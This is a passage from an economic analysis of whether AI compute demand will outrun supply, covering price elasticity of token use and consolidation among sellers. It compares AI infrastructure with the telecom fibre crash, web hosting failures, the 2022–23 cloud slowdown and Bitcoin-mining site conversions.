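The strongest evidence against the Jevons claim comes from Ramp, a company that manages spending for tens of thousands of American businesses. These businesses' spending on tokens rose 42 per cent in July 2026, then 1.5 per cent over August and September together and 1.65 per cent in October. Growth slowed first among the largest 1 per cent of customers, who account for about 80 per cent of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, said the paradox no longer held, because many business tasks do not need a smarter model and price cuts bring in little new work once a model is good enough.

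When the price halves, total spending changes by the same factor as compute did in the formula, 2^(e − 1), so falling prices and flat spending suggest an elasticity of about 1. In Ramp's figures, spending still rose slowly rather than falling as Glyman's description implies. But some of the extra use would have come from new customers and better models even without a price cut, so the response to price alone was probably below 1 in those months.

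Ramp's customers spent 12 per cent more in the week to 15 November than a month earlier, buying 27.2 per cent more tokens at an average price 11.2 per cent lower. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that, across the market, paid token use rose 79 per cent, the average price fell 39 per cent and spending rose 8 per cent, after a 40 per cent increase in October. The two sources differ sharply on October, presumably because Ramp counts American companies and the wider figures include other buyers.

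An elasticity calculated from these figures depends on how fast use would have grown if prices had not changed. The table compares the changes in volume and price after dividing out an assumed rate for that growth.

| Source | No other growth | Other growth of 10% a month | Other growth of 20% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, mid-October to mid-November | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| EconoTimes, October to November | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

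The same month's data can therefore support either side. Optimists can cite the first column, but the true figure is probably further to the right, because AI use was growing quickly for reasons other than price.

Anthropic reported in its prospectus that price cuts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million, according to 资本记事's *杰文斯悖论失灵，AI降温面临重估* (2026), a Chinese commentary that considers the Jevons paradox to have failed. That is small relative to the company's third-quarter revenue of almost $17 billion. It suggests that the cuts didn't pay for themselves in the short run, though Anthropic may have made them to keep customers from leaving.

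The economists Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar borderline result in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. They estimated short-run elasticities just above 1 and concluded that the scope for a Jevons effect was limited. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the compute used per task would raise total compute demand by 7 per cent.

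They call the estimate preliminary, and it could be wrong in either direction. It could overstate how much total demand responds to price, because developers on OpenRouter can change models by editing a line of code, so they react to prices more readily than a bank that has spent a year approving one supplier. A price cut on one model can also raise its sales by winning users from rivals, without adding to total use. In a separate paper, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Fradkin found that some new models mainly attract new use while others mainly take it from competitors. The estimate could also be too low, because short-run estimates leave out uses that people have yet to invent.

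### Fewer sellers

The Jevons claim assumes that sellers pass their savings on to customers, and consolidation could make that less likely. If compute per task halves but sellers cut the price by only 40 per cent, the price elasticity of demand must be nearly 1.4 to keep the machines busy. If they cut the price by 30 per cent, the elasticity must be about 1.9, far above the estimate of Demirer and colleagues.

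Having few sellers doesn't by itself stop prices from following costs. In a standard model by the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, n identical companies each choose how much to sell, and the price settles at

p = cost / (1 − 1/(n × e))

If the number of sellers (n) and the elasticity of demand (e) stay the same, halving the cost halves the price, whether there are four sellers or forty. But the markup rises as n falls. At an elasticity of 1.2, four sellers charge 1.26 times their cost and two sellers charge 1.71 times. If two of the four disappear in the same period as the cost halves, the price falls by only 32 per cent and demand for compute drops 20 per cent. With all four still competing, demand for compute would have risen 15 per cent.

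Two surviving labs would probably make less profit than this model implies. Companies that host open-weight models would still undercut them. Anthropic's average token price also halved in three months, which suggests that the leading labs were competing fiercely in late 2026. The survivors might also spend their wider margins on training, as labs A and B could in the earlier example. If they kept the money instead, the owners of a failed lab's machines would face a smaller market for inference, even as AI became cheaper to run.

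## What the telecom bust and earlier data-centre gluts show

Telecom companies went through a similar sequence a generation ago. From 1997, internet traffic roughly doubled every year and customers paid steadily less to send it, yet many of the companies that built the networks went bankrupt. People who expect an AI glut often cite this crash, which is also the best-documented case of what new owners did with a failed company's network.

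### The fibre boom and the traffic myth

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American phone markets to more competition. Over the next five years, companies spent more than $500 billion on fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks, according to Litan's *The Telecommunications Crash* (2002). *Year 2000 fiber deployment in North America expected to reach 11 million* (Lightwave, 2000) reported a forecast that long-distance carriers would lay 11 million kilometres of fibre in 2000, over four times as much as in 1997. Thirteen new carriers had opened fibre networks in three years, and the four largest companies' share of long-distance fibre fell from nearly three-quarters in 1996 to 30 per cent in 1999.

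The new carriers often built side by side. Gerena, in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, describes companies in Washington, D.C., laying cable next to cable a rival had laid the month before, until the mayor halted the digging. Like the four labs in the earlier example, each carrier was planning for a large share of the same traffic.

They also expected far too much traffic. Executives and officials repeated that internet traffic was doubling every three months or every 100 days, which would mean growth of more than twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, could find no hard data behind the claim. In *Internet growth*, he estimated that traffic on the main American networks had doubled about once a year since early 1997. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, 500 million users would each have been moving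 1.5 million bits a second around the clock by 2000, when most had modems that could carry at most 28,000.

The claim was roughly true for a short time. *Growth in the "New Economy"*, a paper by the economist Douglas Galbi, cites growth of 1,000 per cent a year in 1995 and 1996, falling to 100 per cent in the following two years. Odlyzko (2010) traced the 100-day version to an April 1998 report by the US Commerce Department, which attributed it to UUNET, the internet network of the phone company WorldCom. In another mailing-list message, Odlyzko explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network. Officials had presented growth in one company's capacity as growth in demand across the internet. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, because the most quoted growth rates for compute measure how much companies install, and customers may not pay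 for all of it.

For example, a carrier that expected traffic to double every 100 days and built for two years of growth would have prepared for about 158 times its starting traffic. If traffic doubled once a year instead, it would have grown only fourfold in that time and filled 2.5 per cent of the network. Filling the rest would have taken another five years.

Odlyzko also studied the link between the Swiss university network, SWITCH, and the United States. From May 1996 to February 2001, traffic towards Switzerland grew about twentyfold (88 per cent a year), while the link's capacity grew about a hundredfold (165 per cent a year). When SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link at the end of 1998, traffic growth sped up only briefly before returning to its usual rate. This is evidence against the idea that spare capacity quickly creates its own demand, although it comes from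 a single academic network.

### How much fibre lay unused

Estimates of how much of the fibre network was in use in 2001 and 2002 range from 2 to 35 per cent because they count different things. Carriers call a strand "lit" once it is connected to the equipment that sends light through it, and "dark" until then. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) sorts out the most quoted figures, several of which came from the investment bank Merrill Lynch. The American Prospect, citing the New York Times, reported that companies had spent $35 billion laying fibre worldwide in the previous two years.

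| What the estimate counts | Share in use |
|---|---|
| Long-distance capacity in North America, 2002 (Litan) | 2% at most |
| Average traffic on active American networks, March 2001 (Merrill Lynch) | 3% |
| The same, April 2002, counting reserve capacity as well (Merrill Lynch) | 10.7% |
| Fibre laid worldwide in the previous two years (The American Prospect) | 5% lit |
| All strands in American carriers' networks (Merrill Lynch) | 35% lit |
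| Long-run average traffic on American networks (Merrill Lynch) | 15% |

Carriers must build for peak traffic, so even a healthy network uses little of its capacity on average. Odlyzko (2003), in *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way*, found that the internet's main lines normally ran at 10 to 15 per cent of capacity and did not consider this wasteful. Merrill Lynch's figure of 10.7 per cent was about 30 per cent below the normal level. That was a serious glut, but far smaller than the 97 per cent idle capacity that newspapers inferred from the bank's first report. The average also combined established carriers that were nearly full on some routes with newcomers that had hardly any traffic.

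Suppliers concluded the opposite from the same data. The fibre maker OFS Fitel multiplied the average use of 10.7 per cent by ten, its estimate of the ratio of peak to average traffic, and warned that carriers would run short of capacity that winter. The Telecommunications Industry Association also forecast a shortage by 2003. Merrill Lynch put the ratio at five or six, which implied peak use of 54–64 per cent. The shortage never came. Dell and CoreWeave now say that AI demand is outrunning supply. They are as confident as equipment makers were in 2002, but they have better evidence because data centres are full.

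Dark fibre wasted less money than the percentages of unused strands suggest. The strands are only a small part of what a cable costs, according to Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery*, and most of the expense is digging the trench and laying the cable. Carriers that were already digging trenches therefore put in extra strands for later. In an AI data centre the chips are the largest cost, so leaving 65 per cent of the racks switched off would waste far more of the owner's money than leaving 65 per cent of a cable's strands dark.

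Carriers could also multiply the capacity of old fibre by replacing the equipment at each end of a cable, because engineers had learned to send many colours of light through one strand, each carrying its own signal. This worsened the glut at the time but kept the cables competitive for years afterwards. Better software can get more work out of an installed GPU, but new chips don't make old ones faster.

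### Falling prices and loans from equipment makers

Once a cable is operating, sending more data through it costs almost nothing, so carriers with empty networks undercut one another until many could no longer pay their debts. Internet transit is the service of carrying a network's traffic to the rest of the internet. William Norton, a co-founder of the data-centre company Equinix, recorded that its American price fell from about $1,200 a month per megabit per second in 1998 to $120 in 2003. If traffic doubled each year, a carrier that kept its market share earned about three times as much from transit in 2003 as in 1998. That was far too little to support a network built for a hundred times the traffic.

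Telecom equipment makers had lent customers the money to buy the equipment. Lucent, the largest American maker, had promised about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by late 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. Its Canadian rival Nortel had promised about $3 billion. A seller that lends this way makes the sale immediately but carries the risk of default for years, and if the borrower fails, the seller also loses a customer.

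Winstar, a carrier that linked office buildings by radio, had an agreement to borrow up to $2 billion from Lucent. In spring 2001 Lucent refused to make a payment of about $90 million to Winstar, which filed for bankruptcy within weeks. The telecom company IDT bought Winstar's assets for about $42 million, a small fraction of what Lucent had already lent. Lucent survived, much reduced, and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Nortel went bankrupt in 2009. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio is larger relative to its revenue than all of Lucent's promises were, though Nvidia pays only if the site loses value.

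### Two networks through bankruptcy

Global Crossing spent $7 billion on a network that linked more than 200 cities in 27 countries, according to Lightwave's *Global Crossing accepts USD500m bid from Hutchison and ST Telemedia* (2002). Its market value peaked at about $48 billion. It owed $12.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002.

More than 60 companies expressed interest in buying Global Crossing, but an adviser told the court that only three had made credible bids, according to CBS News' *Global Crossing Settles For Less*. In May the creditors turned down $750 million for 79 per cent of the company, which valued all its shares at about $950 million. In August they accepted $250 million for 61.5 per cent, which valued the shares at about $410 million. The buyers were the Hong Kong group Hutchison Whampoa and Singapore Technologies Telemedia (ST Telemedia), a company owned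 by Singapore's government. Hutchison later withdrew, and ST Telemedia took the entire stake, according to Light Reading's *STT Grabs Hutch's GlobalX Stake*.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing to Be Sold at Bargain-Basement Price*, the banks got $300 million in cash and 6 per cent of the new company. The remaining creditors shared 32.5 per cent and $25 million of new debt, and shareholders got nothing. At the price ST Telemedia paid, creditors received about $480 million in total, or 4 cents on the dollar. The banks did much better than that average, since a dealer quoted in GlobalCapital's *Global Trades Up After Hutchison Bows-Out* expected them to recover roughly 23 cents.

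Level 3, a rival carrier, agreed to buy Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3.0 billion, including $1.1 billion of net debt, according to Lightwave's *Level 3 to acquire Global Crossing*. By then Global Crossing's first Atlantic cable, AC1, offered the fastest route between New York and London, according to Capacity Media's *Level 3 plans to acquire Global Crossing*. Global Crossing's shares were worth over four times what the 2002 sale had implied, but ST Telemedia had waited almost nine years and put in more money. The price was still less than half what the network had cost to build.

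360networks, a Canadian carrier, fell further and faster. It finished a cable between North America and Europe in March 2001, $80 million under its $850 million budget, according to Lightwave's *360networks completes transatlantic fiber optic cable* (2001). Lightwave's *360networks sells more than 25 percent capacity on transatlantic network* (2001) reported that the company announced more than $475 million of first-quarter capacity sales in April. It went bankrupt in June. Columbia Ventures, an American investment company, bought the cable for $18 million, according to Network Computing's *CNT Goes Cheap-Sea Diving* (2003).

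The new owner renamed the business Hibernia Atlantic, and its sales director told The Irish Times (*Transatlantic cable to cut telecom costs*) that it expected to cut customers' prices by about 80 per cent. It could charge less because it had to earn a return on only $18 million, while competitors had to earn one on hundreds of millions. Beck, another Hibernia sales director, wrote on a network engineers' mailing list that prices across the Atlantic could never pay for a new cable and that the whole business ran on recycled assets.

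The industrial group Tyco sold its undersea network without going bankrupt, but got no better a price than bankrupt sellers did. Tyco (2004) announced that the Indian carrier VSNL, part of the Tata group, would pay $130 million.

| Network | Cost to build | Price paid | Share of cost | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Crossing | $7bn | $250m for 61.5%, or about $410m for the whole | 6% | Level 3 paid about $3.0bn in 2011, debt included |
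| 360networks' Atlantic cable | $770m | $18m | 2% | Sold in 2016 as part of Hibernia Networks, for $590m |
| Tyco's undersea network | about $3bn | $130m | 4% | Tata runs it as part of its own network |

GTT's $590 million purchase of Hibernia Networks, reported in Lightwave's *GTT to buy Hibernia Networks for $590 million*, included a newer cable that had cost about $300 million. Even so, Columbia Ventures' $18 million purchase was the better bargain of the two Atlantic deals. But a low purchase price did not guarantee a profit. The telecom analyst Alan Mauldin warned in Le Maistre's *VSNL Buys Tyco's Subsea Network* that undersea networks cost a lot to maintain and earned very little at the prices of the time.

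The Atlantic cables took well over a decade to fill, if they filled at all. Companies laid ten of them between 1998 and 2003 for $10 billion and then none for twelve years, according to International Business Times' *Hibernia Networks Bets Speed Of New Fiber Optic Cable Will Win Customers*. Mauldin said in 2015 that about 20 per cent of potential capacity between New York and London was in use. Hibernia's commercial director said that existing cables were close to saturation, but he was promoting a new one. He and Mauldin may also have been measuring different things, since potential capacity includes what a cable could carry with newer equipment at its ends.

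If AI hardware sold at these prices, it would fetch a smaller share of its cost than in any of the earlier Broadcom examples except the total loss. If Anthropic defaulted at the start and its racks sold for 5 per cent of their cost, Broadcom would have to pay the senior lenders about $28 billion.

### What investors lost and users gained

Telecom shareholders lost about $2 trillion, by Litan's count, and half a million people lost their jobs. The shareholders' loss was four times what companies had spent on the networks, because most of it was market value created when earlier buyers bid up share prices. Global Crossing's shares, for example, were once worth about seven times the cost of its network. Investors who bought at the peak lost real money, but part of it went to the sellers, including the company's founder, Gary Winnick, who had sold more than $575 million of stock.

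Creditors' losses are a better measure of the damage, because creditors had lent cash. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2004 that American owners had sold some $30 billion of international telecom infrastructure for about $4 billion, according to Network Computing. The $26 billion difference had paid for cables that still worked, and the new owners, and later their customers, could use them.

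Customers gained from the start, and the gain lasted. Litan found that the prices of all major American telecom services except cable television fell after inflation between 1995 and 2002. In *Internet's backbone fuses*, Woolley (2011) found dozens of companies still competing to carry data between big cities at almost no profit. He noted that the market leader, Level 3, was worth $2.7 billion, while the fourth-largest American mobile operator was worth $39 billion. Odlyzko had forecast in *Internet Traffic Growth* that money would move from the main lines towards the edges of the network, where companies sell services to users.

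A crash in GPU rents would benefit AI developers and their customers in the same way, but only while the chips lasted. A company that bought cheap fibre in 2003 could still be using it in 2020, whereas one that bought cheap GPUs in a 2028 crash would have to replace them at full cost by about 2032.

### Exodus and Equinix

The telecom crash also emptied data centres. Exodus Communications ran some of the largest in the United States, renting space and internet connections to companies with websites. It expanded with borrowed money and bought Global Crossing's hosting business in early 2001, just as many of the young internet companies it served were closing. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2001 with more than $3 billion of debt.

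Cable & Wireless, a British telecom group, bought most of Exodus's business for $575 million in cash and took on some of its liabilities. That looked cheap, but customers were still scarce and Exodus had signed long leases on its buildings. Cable & Wireless's American arm also went bankrupt in December 2003, and the hosting company Savvis paid $155 million for its assets. The market recovered only after that, and the telecom company CenturyLink bought Savvis for $2.5 billion in 2011.

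In the earlier example, a buyer who paid two-thirds of a site's original cost could profit at a rent that ruined the first owner. The Exodus case shows that this depends on timing, because a second owner who buys too early can fail in the same glut. But if an AI buyer waited two years for the market to recover, a third of the chips' useful life would be gone.

Equinix, founded in 1998, ran the same type of data centre and nearly failed too. Telephone companies, internet providers and large websites rented space in its buildings to connect directly to one another, so each new tenant made the building more useful to the rest. Tenants who moved out would lose those connections, which were hard to replace. Exodus, by contrast, mostly sold space and its own network, which rivals could match.

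At the end of 2002 Equinix merged with ST Telemedia's data-centre business and another Asian operator. ST Telemedia put in new money, and most of Equinix's bondholders accepted cash and shares worth less than they were owed. Existing shareholders kept only a small part of the company, but Equinix avoided bankruptcy and is now the largest company that rents data-centre space to many tenants. The closest equivalents among AI landlords are those with sites near other data centres and their customers, an advantage that remote training campuses lack.

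### The cloud slowdown of 2022 and 2023

More recently, the cloud companies overbuilt without any large failure. During the pandemic, businesses moved work online quickly, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google bought servers to match. When interest rates rose in 2022, customers looked for ways to cut their cloud bills. Growth at Amazon's cloud division fell from 37 per cent a year in early 2022 to 12 per cent in mid-2023.

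Revenue kept growing, so the companies could absorb the surplus by buying less. Worldwide server shipments fell by about a fifth in 2023. The cloud companies also kept old machines longer. Microsoft and Alphabet, for example, extended the lives of their servers around that time. Meta, which had also overbuilt, cancelled several data-centre projects and redesigned others for AI. It recorded a $1.3 billion charge for the abandoned assets in 2022 but still made a large profit that year.

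Suppliers bore much of the loss. Intel made most of the processors in those servers, and its data-centre revenue fell by about a fifth in 2023, partly because it was losing sales to AMD and customers were spending more on GPUs.

The big owners could manage this because they had paid for the servers from their own profits and had no lenders to satisfy. They also had many thousands of customers who each cut back a little, whereas a neocloud may have two or three who could leave altogether. Both conditions hold less well in 2026, as Alphabet's capital spending has exceeded its operating cash flow and Microsoft's backlog depends heavily on OpenAI. The earlier slowdown also involved much smaller sums, and it ended as AI brought in new customers.

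### From Bitcoin mines to AI data centres

Bitcoin mining is the most recent example of what a failed computing business leaves behind. Miners earn coins by running specialised machines that perform one calculation over and over. In 2021 they borrowed heavily to buy more machines, often using the machines themselves as security. The price of Bitcoin then fell by about three-quarters in a year, while electricity became more expensive.

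Core Scientific, one of the largest American Bitcoin miners, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. Early in 2023 it gave one of its lenders, NYDIG, about 27,000 machines to cancel a $38.6 million debt, or about $1,400 a machine. NYDIG could only run the machines or sell them to other miners, and the price of mining machines had already fallen by around 80 per cent from its peak. Although prices collapsed and companies failed, most machines kept running, and the total computing power devoted to Bitcoin stayed close to its record.

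Core Scientific's sites fared better than its machines. The company left bankruptcy in January 2024, and in June it signed twelve-year contracts, worth $3.5 billion, to host CoreWeave's GPUs on about 200 megawatts of its capacity. That is about $1.5 million per megawatt a year, close to the yearly cost per megawatt of a new building in Epoch AI's model, although CoreWeave was also paying for much of the conversion. Also in June, CoreWeave offered about $1 billion for the company. A year later it offered about $9 billion in shares, which Core Scientific's shareholders rejected as too little.

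Three other companies that became known for mining, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, are building data centres for Anthropic's TPUs. They account for 830 of the 1,428 megawatts at the five sites that Epoch AI examined. The table shows each site's debt per megawatt.

| Site | Company | Capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20bn | $8.5m |
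| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73bn | $8.4m |
| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25bn | $13.3m |

JLL forecasts that a new data-centre building will cost $11.3 million per megawatt, so the former miners have saved little or nothing on construction. A Bitcoin mine is typically a shed with large fans and no backup power, which is useless for racks that need liquid cooling. Only Lake Mariner was a working mine, on the site of an old coal power station, and TeraWulf is putting up new buildings there. The companies mainly contributed land with permission to draw hundreds of megawatts. Epoch AI lists the power connection, and the completed studies and permits behind it, among the inputs that make such a site valuable.

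The Bitcoin-mining machines were no use for AI because their chips can only mine. GPUs that had mined other currencies could be reused. CoreWeave began in 2017 by mining Ether on GPUs, and bought more of them cheaply from struggling miners before it started renting them out. An AI data centre is more like CoreWeave's early business than Core Scientific's, since its chips suit many kinds of work.

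The conversions succeeded because the AI industry was short of power just when mining became less profitable. If AI computing were in a glut, a site's owner would need a tenant from another industry, and few industries use several hundred megawatts in one place. Bitcoin miners do, but they go where electricity is cheapest and could not pay close to $1.5 million a year per megawatt.

### How far the parallels hold

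| | Telecom fibre, 1996–2002 | Web hosting, 1999–2003 | Cloud, 2022–23 | Bitcoin mining, 2021–22 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset life | 25 years or more | Buildings: decades | Servers: four to six years | Machines: about 16 months | Chips: about six years; buildings: 20 or more |
| Unused at the worst point | 65–98%, depending on the measure | No reliable total | Not published | Little, since most machines kept running | Very little so far; 1.4% of data-centre space vacant |
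| Source of funds | Shares, bonds, equipment makers' loans | Shares and bonds | The owners' profits | Shares and loans secured on machines | Hyperscalers' profits, shares, and growing debt backed by chip makers |
| Buyers for a failed owner's assets | Three credible bids for Global Crossing | Few, and Exodus's first buyer failed | None needed | Few for machines, several for power | Perhaps half a dozen for the largest sites |
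| Growth in demand | About 100% a year | Fell as internet companies closed | 12% a year at Amazon's low point | None, since the supply of new coins is fixed | Installed compute tripled in 2025; paid use is growing fast but unevenly |

The telecom crash is the most troubling of these cases for AI investors because traffic kept doubling every year while carriers went bankrupt. The carriers failed because they had borrowed against much faster growth, and because their networks cost so little to run that they had no reason to stop cutting prices. AI companies have also borrowed against fast growth, and running a GPU accounts for only a fraction of its full cost.

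In the telecom boom, as in the AI boom, sales between suppliers made the market look larger. Carriers swapped and leased one another's fibre, and many recorded the swaps as revenue. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* finds that companies built too much only when it counts these shared miles along with the fibre each company owned. By that account, there was less physical overbuilding than there seemed to be, but the companies' finances were worse than they looked. In AI, a single cluster may appear in CoreWeave's backlog, Microsoft's backlog and OpenAI's plans, so adding the announcements together overstates both the capacity and the money behind it.

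Those who reject the parallel have strong evidence that AI capacity is being used. Most fibre was dark at the height of the telecom boom, whereas GPUs were very hard to rent for much of 2026. AI companies' revenue also provides a check on demand, of a kind that telecom forecasters ignored. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, more than five times its level five months earlier, according to Epoch AI. Todd also found that most forecasters had expected too little from AI, while telecom executives' forecasts were many times too high.

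The two booms also have different causes. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) argues that the telecom boom makes sense only in light of the technical and regulatory changes of the time, when a new law opened a market that a few companies had controlled to dozens of inexperienced ones. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta do much of the AI building and were highly profitable before it began. So 2022–23 is a better guide to how they would behave in a glut, while the telecom crash is a better guide to the neoclouds and to developers with a single large tenant.

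The difference in asset life supports both sides. Suppose an industry has twice the capacity its customers need, stops building, and retires the same amount of capacity each year. If demand grows by 10 per cent a year, it catches up with capacity after about 2.3 years in a chip industry whose machines last six years, and after about five years in a cable industry whose networks last 25. At 30 per cent growth, the times are about 1.5 and 2.3 years. A chip glut should therefore end sooner, though the example slightly understates how long it would last, because most chips are new after a boom and fewer would retire in the first years than the example assumes.

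The shorter life of chips is bad for lenders. ST Telemedia held Global Crossing's cables through eight poor years and then sold them for several times what it had paid. A lender that repossesses a rack has to find a tenant while the chips are still competitive, and a glut of two or three years would use up about half of their earning life. The power connection and the building can be held through a long glut, as fibre was, but they make up only about a third of an AI site's cost.
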